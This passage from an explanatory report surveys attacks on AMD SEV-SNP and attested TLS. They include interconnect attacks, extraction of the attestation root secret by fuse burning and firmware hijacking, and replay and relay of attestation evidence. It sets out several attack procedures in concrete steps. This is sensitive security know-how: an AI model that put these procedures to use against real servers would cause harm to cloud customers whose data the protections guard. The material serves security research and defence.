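Fabricked uses such a rule to block the secure processor's writes to the RMP. The attacker installs a modified BIOS that leaves out the request to lock the device rules, and the secure processor does not check whether they are locked. The hypervisor writes its own entries into the memory reserved for the RMP. It then adds a device rule that sends the table's addresses to a place where no device answers, and starts SEV-SNP. The fabric discards everything the secure processor writes to the table, and start-up finishes without an error. The hypervisor then removes the rule, and the RMP still contains the hypervisor's entries.

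The attacks on the context page then work as before. In 1,006 runs, switching on debug mode took an average of 1.59 milliseconds and 1.97 tries, close to the two tries expected by chance. Forging an attestation report worked every time.

Schlüter and colleagues explain that checking the lock would not be enough, because a hostile BIOS could add the false rule before setting the lock. The secure processor would also have to recompute its own map of memory after locking the rules.

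In November 2026 an ETH Zurich team published Mior, which diverts the secure processor's reads as well as its writes. It sends them to a device the attacker controls, according to the attack's website, *Mior* (2026). The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes how the team used a graphics card for this. The researchers believe that the secure processor reads back some of the values it has written to check that they arrived. In an attack like Fabricked, where no device responds, such a read would return only 1s. A graphics card has its own memory, so it can store each value and return it when the processor reads it back. Start-up then completes normally, but part of the real RMP remains unwritten, including the entry that protects the table itself.

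Mior switched on debug mode in all 1,000 attempts and also produced false attestation reports. Both worked with ciphertext hiding on. In debug mode, the secure processor gives the hypervisor decrypted data, so the hypervisor doesn't need to read the ciphertext.

Fabricked and Mior both require control of the BIOS as well as the hypervisor, so fewer attackers can use them. Many motherboards have a separate chip that accepts only a BIOS signed by the manufacturer, which may stop an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor. It doesn't stop a cloud company that designs its own boards, as the large ones often do. SEV-SNP takes no account of that chip, so a customer can't rely on the attestation report to show that the BIOS is genuine.

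### Borrowing the secure processor's privileges

BreakFAST requires control of only the hypervisor and does not alter the RMP written by the secure processor. It targets the Control Fabric, which holds settings for every component on the chip. Requests on the Infinity Fabric carry a privilege level from 0, the highest, to 7. The secure processor has level 0 and the hypervisor has level 7, so the hardware blocks the hypervisor from changing critical settings.

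*BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) gets around this with a confused-deputy attack, in which an attacker tricks a trusted program into using a privilege the attacker lacks. The hypervisor can choose the addresses of some of the chip's internal components, so it places one of them over memory that belongs to one of its own guests. It then requests a routine service on that memory from the secure processor, such as moving a page. The secure processor's firmware checks that the address is in permitted memory, then writes data that the attacker chose. The fabric delivers that data to the component instead of to memory, with the highest privilege.

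The attack is named after FASTREG, the component the researchers used. The Control Fabric's settings occupy a 4-gigabyte range of addresses, and FASTREG gives access to one megabyte of that range at a time. *BreakFAST* (2026), the attack's website, describes two diverted writes, one to select the megabyte and the other to change a setting within it.

The team used this to turn off SEV-SNP's protection in the IOMMU, the unit that controls which memory the server's devices can reach. The main cores check their own accesses against the RMP, and the IOMMU does the same for devices such as network cards. Once the IOMMU's checks are off, the hypervisor can use a device to read or change pages that it can't access from a core. The researchers forged attestation reports and switched victim guests into debug mode in 1 to 25 milliseconds. Every attempt succeeded, and the attacks needed no prior knowledge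 of the guest.

### Making memory look out of date

When a core changes a value, the new version may stay in its cache for a while, and memory still holds the old one. AMD's chips normally hide the difference by checking every core's cache for a newer version before answering a request for memory. This is called cache coherence.

In *Staleus*, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) found a way to make the secure processor bypass the caches, so that old cached data could later overwrite its work. They had suspected while investigating RMPocalypse that it already did this, but their experiment on Zen 3 suggested that it did not. The secure processor's requests reach the Data Fabric through a bridge that translates between two signalling standards. The hypervisor can change the bridge setting that determines whether those requests consult the caches.

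For example, memory might hold the value 5 while a core's cache holds the newer value 9. With the setting changed, the secure processor reads 5 while the main cores read 9. If the secure processor writes 7, memory holds 7 only until the cache writes the 9 back over it.

The researchers used both effects to forge the guest context page and switch on debug mode in a guest that had already passed attestation. They could then read and change all of the guest's memory. According to *Staleus*, the attack always succeeds, whatever software the guest runs.

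| Attack | Control needed | Processors tested | Success rate | Demonstrated result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse | Hypervisor | Zen 3, Zen 4, Zen 5 | 100% | Guest memory read and changed; attestation forged |
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and BIOS | Zen 5 | 100% | Guest memory read and changed; attestation forged |
| BreakFAST | Hypervisor | Zen 4, Zen 5 | 100% | Debug mode switched on; attestation forged |
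| Staleus | Hypervisor | Zen 4, Zen 5 | 100% | Context page forged; guest memory read and changed |
| Mior | Hypervisor, BIOS and a device such as a graphics card | Zen 5 | 1,000 of 1,000 debug attempts | Guest memory read and changed; attestation forged |

The researchers tested one processor model per generation. Generations missing from the table may still be vulnerable. The Fabricked team had no suitable motherboard for Zen 3 or Zen 4, and the Mior team considers both potentially affected.

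### Why one fix left the next route open

Giersfeld and colleagues call this family XCA, short for interconnect corruption attacks. Its attacks abuse different settings, so a fix for one doesn't necessarily stop the others. Locking the device rules and checking them for overlaps would stop Fabricked, but BreakFAST moves internal components through other registers, and Staleus doesn't redirect anything. The Mior team says the flaw it exploits is unrelated to the one behind Fabricked, and its attack worked on firmware from before and after the Fabricked fix.

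AMD had tried to prevent this kind of interference by having the secure processor's firmware check that the RMP and other critical data are in memory and don't overlap with any device. But the firmware checks a description of the routes, while the attacker changes the routes themselves or the way the hardware handles requests along them. The firmware has no independent way to confirm where its data went. Reading the data back isn't enough, because a graphics card can return the right answer. AMD can't deny untrusted software all access to the fabric's settings, because that software needs to change some of them to make the server work. Outsiders can't easily list which settings are dangerous either, because AMD documents little of the fabric, and the Zurich researchers had to work out much of it by experiment.

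As a broader repair, Schlüter and colleagues propose that the fabric always apply the memory rules to the secure processor's memory requests, as it does to those of the main cores. They could not tell whether this would require new processors. If every part of the fabric enforced the change, BreakFAST and Mior should fail along with Fabricked, because all three depend on such requests ending up somewhere other than memory. It would not stop Staleus, whose requests do reach memory. Giersfeld and colleagues also attribute BreakFAST partly to the secure processor's use of its highest privilege even for routine services that don't need it.

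### Why TDX is not exposed in the same way

Staleus states that its attack does not apply to TDX. The attack gives a co-processor a different view of memory from that of the main cores, but the TDX module runs on the main cores, and Intel has no equivalent of AMD's secure processor at the root of TDX.

Researchers are less certain whether the other interconnect attacks would work on Intel's processors. Intel checks the BIOS's work with signed modules and the MCHECK routine, both of which run on the main cores. The Fabricked team found no public information about how Intel's processors route memory requests and could not run experiments to test these checks. Google's reviewers had considered a hostile BIOS when they examined TDX and found no weakness, though they too complained of missing specifications and source code. BreakFAST calls it an open question whether Intel's chips have a similar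 flaw, since they contain their own co-processors and internal control networks, which nobody has fully studied for such flaws.

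## Extracting the root secret behind AMD's attestation keys

The attacks in the previous section change what AMD's secure processor signs, but they don't reveal the key it signs with. In May 2026, Muyan Shen and Yu Qin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported a software-only attack on EPYC Milan, the Zen 3 generation that introduced SEV-SNP. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes how they extracted the secret from which a Milan chip derives all its VCEKs.

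### One key for every firmware version

Attestation in the two older versions of SEV relied on a Chip Endorsement Key (CEK). The secure processor derived this key from a secret AMD fused into the chip, and the key stayed the same for the life of the chip. The firmware reported its own version number, which the key did nothing to confirm.

Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019), in *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, extracted this key from three first-generation EPYC (Naples) chips. They exploited a flaw in how the secure processor checked its firmware's signature. AMD had already fixed the flaw, but the processor still accepted older firmware with a valid AMD signature, so they could reinstall a flawed version, run their own code and read out the key.

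Suppose version 3 of the firmware has such a flaw and version 4 fixes it. An attacker installs version 3, extracts the CEK, and signs a statement that the machine is running version 4. A customer can't distinguish this statement from one signed by a machine that has the fix.

The stolen key also endangers guests on other servers. Buhren and colleagues describe how an administrator could use a CEK from any chip to pose as the destination for a migrating guest. The guest's current server then exports the guest's memory under keys that the administrator can unwrap, even if that server's firmware has no flaw.

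AMD could have stopped old firmware from loading by revoking the key that signed it, but CEKs already stolen would have stayed valid. Buhren and colleagues instead proposed mixing the firmware version into the endorsement key. AMD adopted a similar design for SEV-SNP, the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). According to AMD's white paper, this design prevents an older TCB version from being passed off as a newer one.

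### A chain that runs only one way

The VCEK depends on a hash function, H, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. AMD uses the standard function SHA-384. Each firmware component has a security version number between 0 and 255, which AMD raises when it needs to leave a flawed version behind. The processor derives a seed for each number from the one above it:

seed(255) = root secret

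seed(i − 1) = H(seed(i))

In a smaller chain with eight versions, numbered 0 to 7, the root secret is seed(7):

| Version | Times the root secret is hashed | Status in this example |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | Not yet released |
| 6 | 1 | Not yet released |
| 5 | 2 | Current |
| 4 | 3 | Outdated |
| 3 | 4 | Has a known flaw |
| 2 | 5 | Outdated |
| 1 | 6 | Outdated |
| 0 | 7 | Outdated |

The BootROM, a permanent program that the secure processor runs first, reads the version number from the firmware's signed header. It hashes the root secret the number of times required for that version and blocks further access to the secret before the firmware starts.

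An attacker who reinstalls version 3 and takes control of it gets seed(3), and can hash it repeatedly to get seed(2), seed(1) and seed(0). To get seed(4), the attacker would have to find the input that H turns into seed(3), which is impractical. A customer who requires version 5 checks the report against AMD's certificate for that chip at version 5, so a signature made with an older key fails.

AMD designed newer firmware to be able to compute the older keys. *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022) explains that an operator may report a lower version than the one running, so that attestation keeps working through an update. The firmware doesn't allow the operator to report a higher version. But anyone who has seed(7) can compute all eight seeds, including those for firmware versions 6 and 7, which AMD hasn't written yet.

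A real report covers four components: the secure processor's boot loader, its operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware and the main cores' microcode. Each has its own hash chain, and in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren, Jacob, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) worked out how AMD combines them. After the right number of hashes in the first chain, the processor puts eight zero bytes in front of the seed and hashes it once more. The result starts the next chain.

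An attacker with the seed for an old boot loader can therefore claim any version, even 255, for the components that come after it. Buhren, Jacob and colleagues do not count this as a vulnerability, because the outdated component has higher privileges than the components whose version numbers the attacker inflates. Customers still have to set a minimum version for every component, because a high microcode version can't be trusted if the boot loader is out of date.

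A more serious limit is that the chain uses the firmware's version number but not its code, and only the firmware's signature ties the two together. If an attacker gets their own code accepted with version number 255, the BootROM gives that code seeds that are as useful to the attacker as the root secret.

### Voltage glitching in 2021

Buhren, Jacob and colleagues were the first to extract the root secret, and they needed physical access. When a server starts, the BootROM loads a public key from a flash chip on the motherboard and compares the key's hash with one stored in the BootROM. If the hashes match, it uses the key to check the firmware.

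The researchers briefly lowered the processor's supply voltage during that comparison to cause errors. The error made the BootROM accept the researchers' own key once in several hundred attempts. Restarting after a failed attempt took about three seconds, so they could try more than 1,100 times an hour. After they tuned the timing, the attack succeeded in under an hour on average on each of three chips, one each from Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3. The equipment cost about $42.

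They signed their own firmware, gave it version 255, and derived the Zen 3 chip's VCEK for every possible combination of versions. As proof, they published signatures over the title of their paper, which anyone could verify with public keys from AMD's servers.

On the Zen 2 chip, the researchers also installed firmware that ignored the guest's ban on debugging, so the host could decrypt the guest's memory. The guest's measurement doesn't cover the secure processor's firmware, so attestation still succeeded.

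An attacker can buy a chip, glitch it and use its keys against customers of any server. Buhren, Jacob and colleagues proposed mixing a hash of the firmware's code into the seed instead of the firmware's version number. An attacker's firmware would then receive only seeds tied to its own code. However, every update would change the key, even if it fixed no security flaw, and operators could no longer report an older version.

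### MilanLaunchy: running code on the secure processor

Shen and Qin extracted the same root secret without opening the server. Their attack requires full control of the host and the ability to rewrite the flash chip that holds the BIOS and the secure processor's firmware. An administrator can often rewrite the chip remotely through the server's management controller.

The first step, MilanLaunchy, exploits a mistake in how Milan handles encrypted firmware. AMD signed the encrypted firmware, so the BootROM checks the signature without checking what the firmware decrypts to. The decryption key is stored in the same flash chip as the firmware. A checksum protects the key, but the secret needed to compute it is identical in every Milan processor. Someone who extracts that secret from one Milan chip can therefore supply a false decryption key to any other.

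Decrypting AMD-signed firmware with a false key turns it into gibberish. The attacker can't choose the whole result, but can search for a key that sets the first four bytes to chosen values. This takes about 2^32 tries, or a few minutes. Controlling eight bytes would take about 2^64 tries, which is infeasible. Four bytes are enough for one instruction that jumps to another address.

The attacker's program is already at that address. If the BootROM rejects the main copy of the firmware, it loads a recovery copy, but it doesn't erase the rejected one from the secure processor's memory. The attacker puts the program in the main copy and the genuine, wrongly decrypted firmware in the recovery copy. The server then starts normally and runs Linux, with the attacker's code on its secure processor.

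AMD had disclosed the underlying flaw in 2021, without technical details. It stopped distributing encrypted firmware for Milan and raised the boot loader's version number. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) correctly calls this a legacy attack that does not work on firmware released since then, but nothing in Milan stops an attacker from reinstalling the old firmware, and AMD can't change the BootROM in chips it has already sold.

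The hash chain still works as intended at this point. The BootROM gives the hijacked firmware only the seed for its own low version number, so an attacker with MilanLaunchy alone can't sign as an up-to-date machine.

### BadFuse: a secret that can be written but not read

A fuse in a chip stores one bit. It starts as 0, and a pulse of current can change it to 1 permanently. Milan's root secret occupies 256 of these fuses. After reading them, the BootROM sets a lock that blocks further reads until the next power cycle. Shen and Qin confirmed that the lock works.

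But the lock doesn't cover the separate circuit that burns fuses. Motherboard makers can legitimately use this circuit to tie a processor permanently to their own BIOS. Shen and Qin found that, with the factory settings, code on the secure processor can also burn fuses that hold secrets. They could not tell whether AMD had left out write protection or had built it but not switched it on. Their attack, BadFuse, recovers the root secret in either of two ways.

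One way to extract the secret is to replace the trust anchor, the hash against which the BootROM checks AMD's public key. Milan has an undocumented option that allows this. If a certain group of fuses isn't empty, the BootROM uses the hash stored there instead of its own. The attacker burns the hash of their own public key into these fuses, signs their own firmware and labels it version 255. The BootROM accepts the firmware and gives it the secret at the top of the key-derivation chain, as it did after a successful voltage glitch.

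The other way recovers the secret one bit at a time. The attacker burns one of the secret's fuses, restarts the server and checks whether the derived key has changed. If it has, the bit was 0 and is now 1. If it hasn't, the bit was already 1, and burning it again does no damage. With a four-bit secret of 1010, the attacker would see this:

| Fuse burned | Derived key | Original bit |
|---|---|---|
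| First | Unchanged | 1 |
| Second | Changed | 0 |
| Third | Unchanged | 1 |
| Fourth | Changed | 0 |

All four fuses now hold 1, but the attacker knows the secret was 1010. Recovering the real secret takes 256 restarts, whereas guessing it all at once could take 2^256 tries.

This method destroys the chip's copy of the secret while reading it. AMD's certificates match keys derived from the original secret, so the chip's own reports should no longer verify, but the attacker can use the recovered secret to sign reports elsewhere that will verify.

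AMD designed an error-correcting code and a checksum for these fuses, but Shen and Qin found both switched off. With both on, the BootROM would repair small changes and would not start after larger ones, which would prevent the attacker from testing every bit. Buhren, Jacob and colleagues proposed adding the firmware's code to the derivation. This would defeat the replacement trust anchor but not this second method, which recovers the root secret itself.

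### What the root secret can sign

An attacker who has the root secret of one Milan chip can use any computer to sign a valid attestation report for any firmware version. In the clinic example, a dishonest cloud company could run the clinic's software on an ordinary server and still pass every check.

The effect is similar to stealing Intel's PCK, but a firmware update can't fix it. Normally AMD can respond to a leaked VCEK by raising a version number, after which customers reject the old key. An attacker with the root secret can compute the new key too, even before AMD releases the update.

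Each chip has its own root secret, so extracting one exposes only that chip's keys. The forged reports also chain to AMD's certificates for Milan, so they can't pass as reports from a newer generation. Customers who accept any Milan processor are still vulnerable, because the attacker can choose which chip to buy and attack.

Cloud companies that sign with a VLEK instead may not be safer. AMD uses the chip's VCEK to protect a VLEK in transit to the server, so an attacker who has the root secret of a chip in such a cloud might also be able to obtain the VLEK. Shen and Qin did not demonstrate this.

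### Which generations are affected

The evidence differs by generation:

| Generation | Root secret or static key extracted | Evidence on MilanLaunchy and BadFuse |
|---|---|---|
| Naples (Zen 1) | Yes, through old firmware in 2019 and glitching in 2021 | Signature covers the decrypted firmware, so MilanLaunchy fails |
| Rome (Zen 2) | Yes, through glitching in 2021 | Not tested; predates SEV-SNP and the VCEK |
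| Milan (Zen 3) | Yes, through glitching in 2021 and software in 2026 | Both worked on the EPYC 7413 |
| Genoa (Zen 4) and Turin (Zen 5) | No known case | An extra check blocks MilanLaunchy; BadFuse not tested |

On Zen 4 and Zen 5, the signed header also contains a hash of the decrypted firmware, so a false decryption key is now detected. Shen and Qin learned this by analysing firmware samples. The hash rules out MilanLaunchy, but it does not show whether the fuses in those chips can be written.

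An attacker on a newer chip would first need another way to run code on the secure processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from late 2025 for such flaws in Milan, Genoa and Turin. In a May 2026 bulletin, AMD (2026) describes a missing lock that could let a host administrator reach a control network inside the chip and possibly run code on the secure processor. On Milan, the secure processor reads its fuses over a network of the same name. If Genoa's and Turin's fuses also lack write protection, a flaw of this kind could expose their root secrets. However, Shen and Qin ran BadFuse only on Milan.

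## Replaying and relaying genuine attestation evidence

An attacker with a stolen signing key can forge attestation evidence, but an attacker can also mislead a customer with genuine evidence that describes the wrong moment or machine. In attestation replay, the attacker presents an old quote or report as new. In attestation relay, the attacker passes off a fresh one from a genuine confidential VM as their own. Neither involves memory replay, in which an interposer makes the processor accept old data from a guest's memory.

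### Old evidence and the missing nonce

A nonce protects the clinic from replay because yesterday's report can't contain today's nonce in its report-data field. Without a nonce, the old report passes, since its signature and launch measurement are still valid. A server that caches evidence to save time creates the same weakness, because a cached report can't contain a nonce the customer has just chosen.

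An old report is of little use to an attacker on its own. Its report-data field normally contains a hash of the guest's public key, and the attacker needs the matching private key to complete a connection. But if that key leaks, the attacker can use the old report repeatedly.

Auditors found this weakness in Private Processing, Meta's system for running AI features such as summaries on WhatsApp messages. The user's phone connects to an SEV-SNP guest meant to keep the messages secret even from Meta. According to Trail of Bits' pre-launch audit, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026), the report-data field held a hash of the server's public key but no nonce, so one report could serve any number of connections.

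The audit describes how dishonest Meta engineers could have exploited this without touching the company's servers. They would buy an AMD processor, start the genuine WhatsApp guest on it, and extract the guest's private key with a physical attack such as memory aliasing. They could then discard the processor and install a program in Meta's network that sends phones the old report, decrypts and records each request, and passes it on to the real service.

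An attacker who extracts the keys of one session can normally read only that session. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that, because the attestation reports lacked a nonce, a single successful extraction would have given the attacker a permanent backdoor. Meta fixed this by including a random value from the phone's first message in every report. According to Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026), the guest generates a new key pair and a new report for each connection request.

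### Outdated versions and outdated vendor data

The auditors also found that WhatsApp read the TCB version from the report without checking it against AMD's certificate for the signing key. Compromised firmware can report a false version but can't derive the signing key for a higher one, so only the certificate is reliable. WhatsApp now checks the certificate and enforces minimum versions built into the app.

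A customer's information about which versions are safe can also be out of date. Suppose version 4 is current in March, and the chip maker discloses a flaw in it in April. The chip maker's data from March still has a valid signature and lists version 4 as current. An attacker who controls how this data reaches the customer can keep supplying the March copy. To prevent this, the data needs an expiry date, and the customer needs a clock that the attacker can't turn back.

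A reliable clock is harder to get when one guest verifies another, as in Private Processing, because the hypervisor normally controls a guest's clock. Meta uses an SEV-SNP feature that gives the guest a time counter the hypervisor can't influence, and the guest sets its clock from an authenticated time server at start-up. The phone also sends the current time and its own minimum versions with each request. The service uses the later of the two times and the higher of the two minimum versions for each component.

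Meta publishes a list of withdrawn software every three hours, and each list's signature expires after 24 hours. An attacker who holds back the newest list can therefore keep withdrawn software in use for about a day at most.

### Forwarding the customer's challenge

A nonce shows that the evidence is fresh, but not that it came from the machine at the other end of the connection. If the evidence contains a nonce and nothing else about the connection, a dishonest server can relay it:

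1. The clinic connects to the dishonest server and sends a nonce.
2. The server sends the same nonce to a genuine confidential VM that runs the software the clinic expects.
3. The VM returns a valid quote containing the nonce.
4. The server passes the quote to the clinic, and every check succeeds.
5. The clinic sends its patient records to the dishonest server.

Sardar (2026), a researcher at TU Dresden, describes the same exchange in conference slides. The usual defence is to include the VM's public key in the quote. The server can still forward messages between the clinic and the VM, but it can't read them or pose as the VM, because it doesn't have the VM's private key.

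This defence fails if the private key leaks from the guest. The dishonest server forwards the nonce as before, receives a fresh quote containing the VM's public key, and uses the leaked private key to prove to the clinic that it is the VM.

*TEE Anchor* argues that, under its assumptions, such a leak would require a physical attack. But several of the attacks on AMD's secure start-up need only software and let the hypervisor access all of a guest's memory, including this key.

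An attacker might also guess a badly generated key. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) points to a flaw in some Zen 5 processors, which could return values that weren't random enough while signalling success. A guest that relied on those values could end up with a predictable key. Its attestation report would still be valid, because the secure processor signs the report-data field without checking how the guest generated the key. The paper doesn't claim that this has happened in any real product.

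An attacker who can read a guest's memory can already spy on that guest, and a relay lets them also intercept customers who meant to reach another machine running the same software. If the guest makes a new key for each connection, as Meta's does, the attacker has to extract that key while the customer is still waiting for an answer.

### Tying evidence to the connection's own secret

Most attested services use TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. A connection starts with a handshake, an exchange of messages in which the two sides use the Diffie–Hellman method to agree on a secret without sending it.

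In a toy version, the numbers 5 and 23 are public. The clinic picks the private number 3 and sends 5³ mod 23 = 10. The VM picks the private number 4 and sends 5⁴ mod 23 = 4. The clinic computes 4³ mod 23 and the VM computes 10⁴ mod 23, and both get the shared secret, 18. With real key sizes, an eavesdropper who sees both messages can't work out the secret.

A dishonest server in the middle must perform a separate handshake with each side. If it picks 2, it sends 5² mod 23 = 2 to both. The clinic then computes the secret 2³ mod 23 = 8, while the VM computes 2⁴ mod 23 = 16. If the VM puts a value derived from its secret in the quote, the clinic can detect the mismatch, even if the VM's private key has leaked. Tying evidence to a particular connection in this way is called channel binding.

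TLS first combines this secret with the opening messages to derive handshake keys, which protect the rest of the handshake. It then combines the secret with a longer record of the handshake to derive application keys, which protect the customer's data.

Many attested services use RA-TLS, which Intel pioneered for SGX. *Why your RA-TLS private key is the weakest link*, a post on a Google Cloud forum, explains that RA-TLS puts the evidence inside the server's certificate, so the client receives it during the handshake. But TLS derives the application keys partly from the handshake messages, including that certificate. For the guest to bind the evidence to those keys, the evidence would have to contain a value that depends on the evidence itself.

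### Formal analyses of attested TLS

Researchers have tested these protocols with ProVerif, a program that can find attacks on a model of a protocol or prove that none exist within the model. The adversary in the model can read, block, change and resend every message. ProVerif treats encryption and signatures as unbreakable, but researchers can give the adversary particular keys to represent a leak.

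*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) used this approach to find diversion attacks. An ordinary TLS certificate ties a server's key to a name, such as the clinic's provider. RA-TLS and a draft standard replaced that certificate with attestation evidence, so a customer could check what software the server was running, but not whose server it was. An attacker can redirect the connection to a different machine running the same software, including one they have tampered with. The evidence comes from the machine the customer has reached, so this is not a relay.

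Adding an ordinary certificate gives the customer a name to check. But *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) warns that a valid certificate and valid evidence can still come from different machines. It proposes TLSLatch, which keeps the ordinary identity check and ties the evidence to data specific to the current connection. TLSLatch doesn't require changes to applications or their TLS libraries.

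In the relay study, Sardar, Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet started from a version of the protocol that already resisted diversion. They tested seven ways of binding evidence during the handshake and also proposed one of their own. One of the values they tried was the early exporter, which software derives from the handshake before it finishes. A later draft, Sardar, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful*, lists which parts of the connection each method ties to the evidence:

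| Value included in the evidence | Used by | Shared secret | Handshake key | Application key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's earlier specification | No | No | No |
| Separate attestation nonce | No product listed | No | No | No |
| Server's public key | No product listed | No | No | No |
| Attestation nonce and public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Meta's updated specification | No | No | No |
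| Early exporter | No product listed | Yes | No | No |
| Early exporter and attestation nonce | No product listed | Yes | No | No |
| Early exporter, attestation nonce and public key | A draft standard | Yes | No | No |
| The researchers' proposal | No product listed | Yes | Yes | No |

The researchers class all seven existing methods as vulnerable to relay because none binds the evidence to the application key. They suspect that no method can do so during the handshake without extra assumptions. But unlike the combination used in products, the three methods that use the early exporter tie the evidence to the shared secret, so they should expose the go-between in the toy example.

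These findings prompted the July 2026 news reports of a basic flaw in remote attestation. SC Media UK's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, which summarises an article in The Register, reports that none of the seven methods prevented relay. It also describes the flaw as a diversion attack, although relay and diversion attacks have different causes and need different fixes. Neither study found a fault in the signatures that Intel's and AMD's processors produce. Van Lare (2026) makes the same distinction in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, though he works for Anjuna, which sells an alternative design.

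### How vendors and standards groups replied

The researchers first reported the relay flaw to a vendor in October 2025. Cocos AI, which makes software for computing on several parties' data inside confidential VMs, published a security advisory in March 2026. The flaw was assigned CVE-2026-33697 and a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. According to the official description, the attack uses TLS keys extracted from the guest. Cocos AI acknowledged the findings and discussed the limits of its design in *TLS and TEEs*.

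Sardar and colleagues compare this score with 5.3 for BadRAM and 5.9 for Fabricked and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest parts of confidential computing. The scores don't support such a broad ranking. TEE.fail, which lets an attacker forge any Intel quote, has no score because Intel and AMD consider physical attacks out of scope.

Some related flaws were simple programming mistakes. In August, Cocos AI disclosed a flaw with a severity score of 9.1 that could make its software accept AMD evidence with an empty or missing report-data field. If a customer's software doesn't check this field, it loses the protection of both the nonce and the public key, so an attacker can relay evidence without a leaked key.

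The Confidential Computing Consortium (an industry group) and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, which develops internet standards) acknowledged the diversion attacks, according to the abstract of a talk on *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*. In July 2026, a project adopted by the consortium declared its code vulnerable to relay attacks, and the code was archived days later. The draft standard in the table was withdrawn by its authors that same week. Edgeless Systems published an advisory on July 29, and another vendor, Privasys, moved its TLS libraries to a different design in September.

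Privasys now performs attestation after the handshake. By then both sides have the application keys, so the guest can include a value derived from them in its evidence. The researchers say in a July draft on the IETF website that they believe this method alone can bind evidence to the application key. Trail of Bits had recommended an IETF proposal of this kind after auditing WhatsApp.

In September, Sardar and colleagues wrote that Contrast and Meta's system were still vulnerable. Meta's white paper of October 20 still describes putting the evidence in the certificate during the handshake, and doesn't discuss the relay finding.

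The IETF has not settled on a design. According to Sardar (2026), its SEAT working group, which is developing a standard for attested connections, is the first IETF group to have formal analysis in its charter. A competing proposal in the group keeps attestation in the handshake and repeats it later. Sardar and colleagues object that its binding contains no shared secret, and that the extra step adds complexity if attestation after the handshake is enough. *Early Attestation is Broken*, an expired draft, complained that the competing proposal took up two-thirds of a meeting despite being outside the group's charter. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, so none of these documents is an official position.

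Another IETF group is working on the link between keys and evidence. Verifiers often check the evidence and the TLS private key separately, so an attacker can combine genuine evidence with a different key. In March 2026, Reddy (2026) announced a draft responding to this problem.

### What a quote never says

Even perfect channel binding only proves that the customer is connected to a particular guest on a genuine processor. The evidence doesn't show where that processor is or who can open the server, so the customer can't use it to rule out the physical access that the interposer attacks require.

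Attestation evidence can identify the chip. AMD's VCEK certificate contains a chip identifier, and a TDX quote contains a platform identifier. But a customer needs a trustworthy list to know which company each identifier belongs to.

WhatsApp originally accepted any AMD chip. Its auditors, Trail of Bits, pointed out that signing keys extracted from AMD processors were freely available online, and that AMD was still issuing seven-year certificates for those chips. An attacker could have used one of these keys to pose as Meta's server. Trail of Bits recommended that the app use a list of approved chips and check the identifier in AMD's certificate instead of the one in the report, which a forger can choose.

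Meta now publishes the identities of its approved hosts in an external log, so outsiders can check it for chips whose keys are known to be stolen. The auditors consider the problem only partly resolved. Meta plans to add cryptographic proof of a host's identity later.

### Proof of Cloud

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for a customer to check that a guest is running in a particular provider's data center. The system, Data Center Execution Assurance, combines a TDX quote with evidence from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records and signs hashes of a server's start-up software. The cloud provider issues certificates for the TPMs in its own data centers.

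Asking for both kinds of evidence is not enough. In a mix-and-match attack, a dishonest operator runs the guest on a server at home and forwards every TPM request to a genuine server in the cloud. The customer receives two genuine signatures over the correct nonce, but from different machines.

The proposal's strongest version is for customers who rent a whole physical server and install their own hypervisor. It links the two kinds of evidence as follows:

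1. When the server starts, an Intel feature called TXT records hashes of its firmware, its operating system and a program that provides a virtual TPM to the guest. The physical TPM stores these hashes.
2. The physical TPM releases the virtual TPM's signing key only if the hashes match the approved software.
3. The guest includes a hash of the corresponding public key in its TDX quote.
4. The customer checks that both kinds of evidence contain the nonce, that the virtual TPM's signature matches the key named in the quote, and that the two records of the guest's software agree.

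The mix-and-match attack against this version would require the operator to run software on the cloud server that answers requests from the machine at home. Installing that software should change the recorded hashes, and the TPM would then withhold the signing key.

Most customers rent a confidential VM on a server whose hypervisor and virtual TPM the provider controls. For these customers, the system compares the virtual TPM's record of the guest's start-up with the measurements in the TDX quote. A mismatch reveals a crude substitution, but two machines running identical guests could produce matching records. Rezabek and colleagues accept that in this case the guarantee depends on the provider running its systems honestly.

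The researchers prove mathematically that the protocol resists relay, and they built a prototype on Google Cloud's TDX servers. The protocol doesn't currently work with SEV-SNP, which measures a guest only at launch and has no equivalent of the TDX registers that record software loaded later. It also doesn't work in clouds that run an extra layer of software beneath the guest's operating system, because the TPM and TDX records then cover different components.

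Both versions assume that the cloud company won't tamper with its own servers, because the damage to its reputation would outweigh any gain. That argument is weaker if a government orders the company to cooperate, or if one technician acts alone. The researchers also assume that nobody altered the server before it reached the data center, which excludes a DDRop board fitted during shipping.

The proof also assumes that attackers can't forge hardware signatures, but TEE.fail showed that an attacker with a stolen PCK can forge TDX quotes. Such an attacker would still need TPM evidence from the right cloud, but might get it by renting a server there and naming that server's TPM key in the forged quote. Proof of Cloud makes forgery harder, but its formal guarantee doesn't cover an attacker with a stolen PCK.

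## Attacks on a running guest that leave its attestation valid

An attacker can attack a guest after it passes attestation, without tampering with the evidence. In the clinic example, the clinic's own software starts on a genuine, unaltered processor and every check succeeds. The cloud company then interferes with the guest while it runs.

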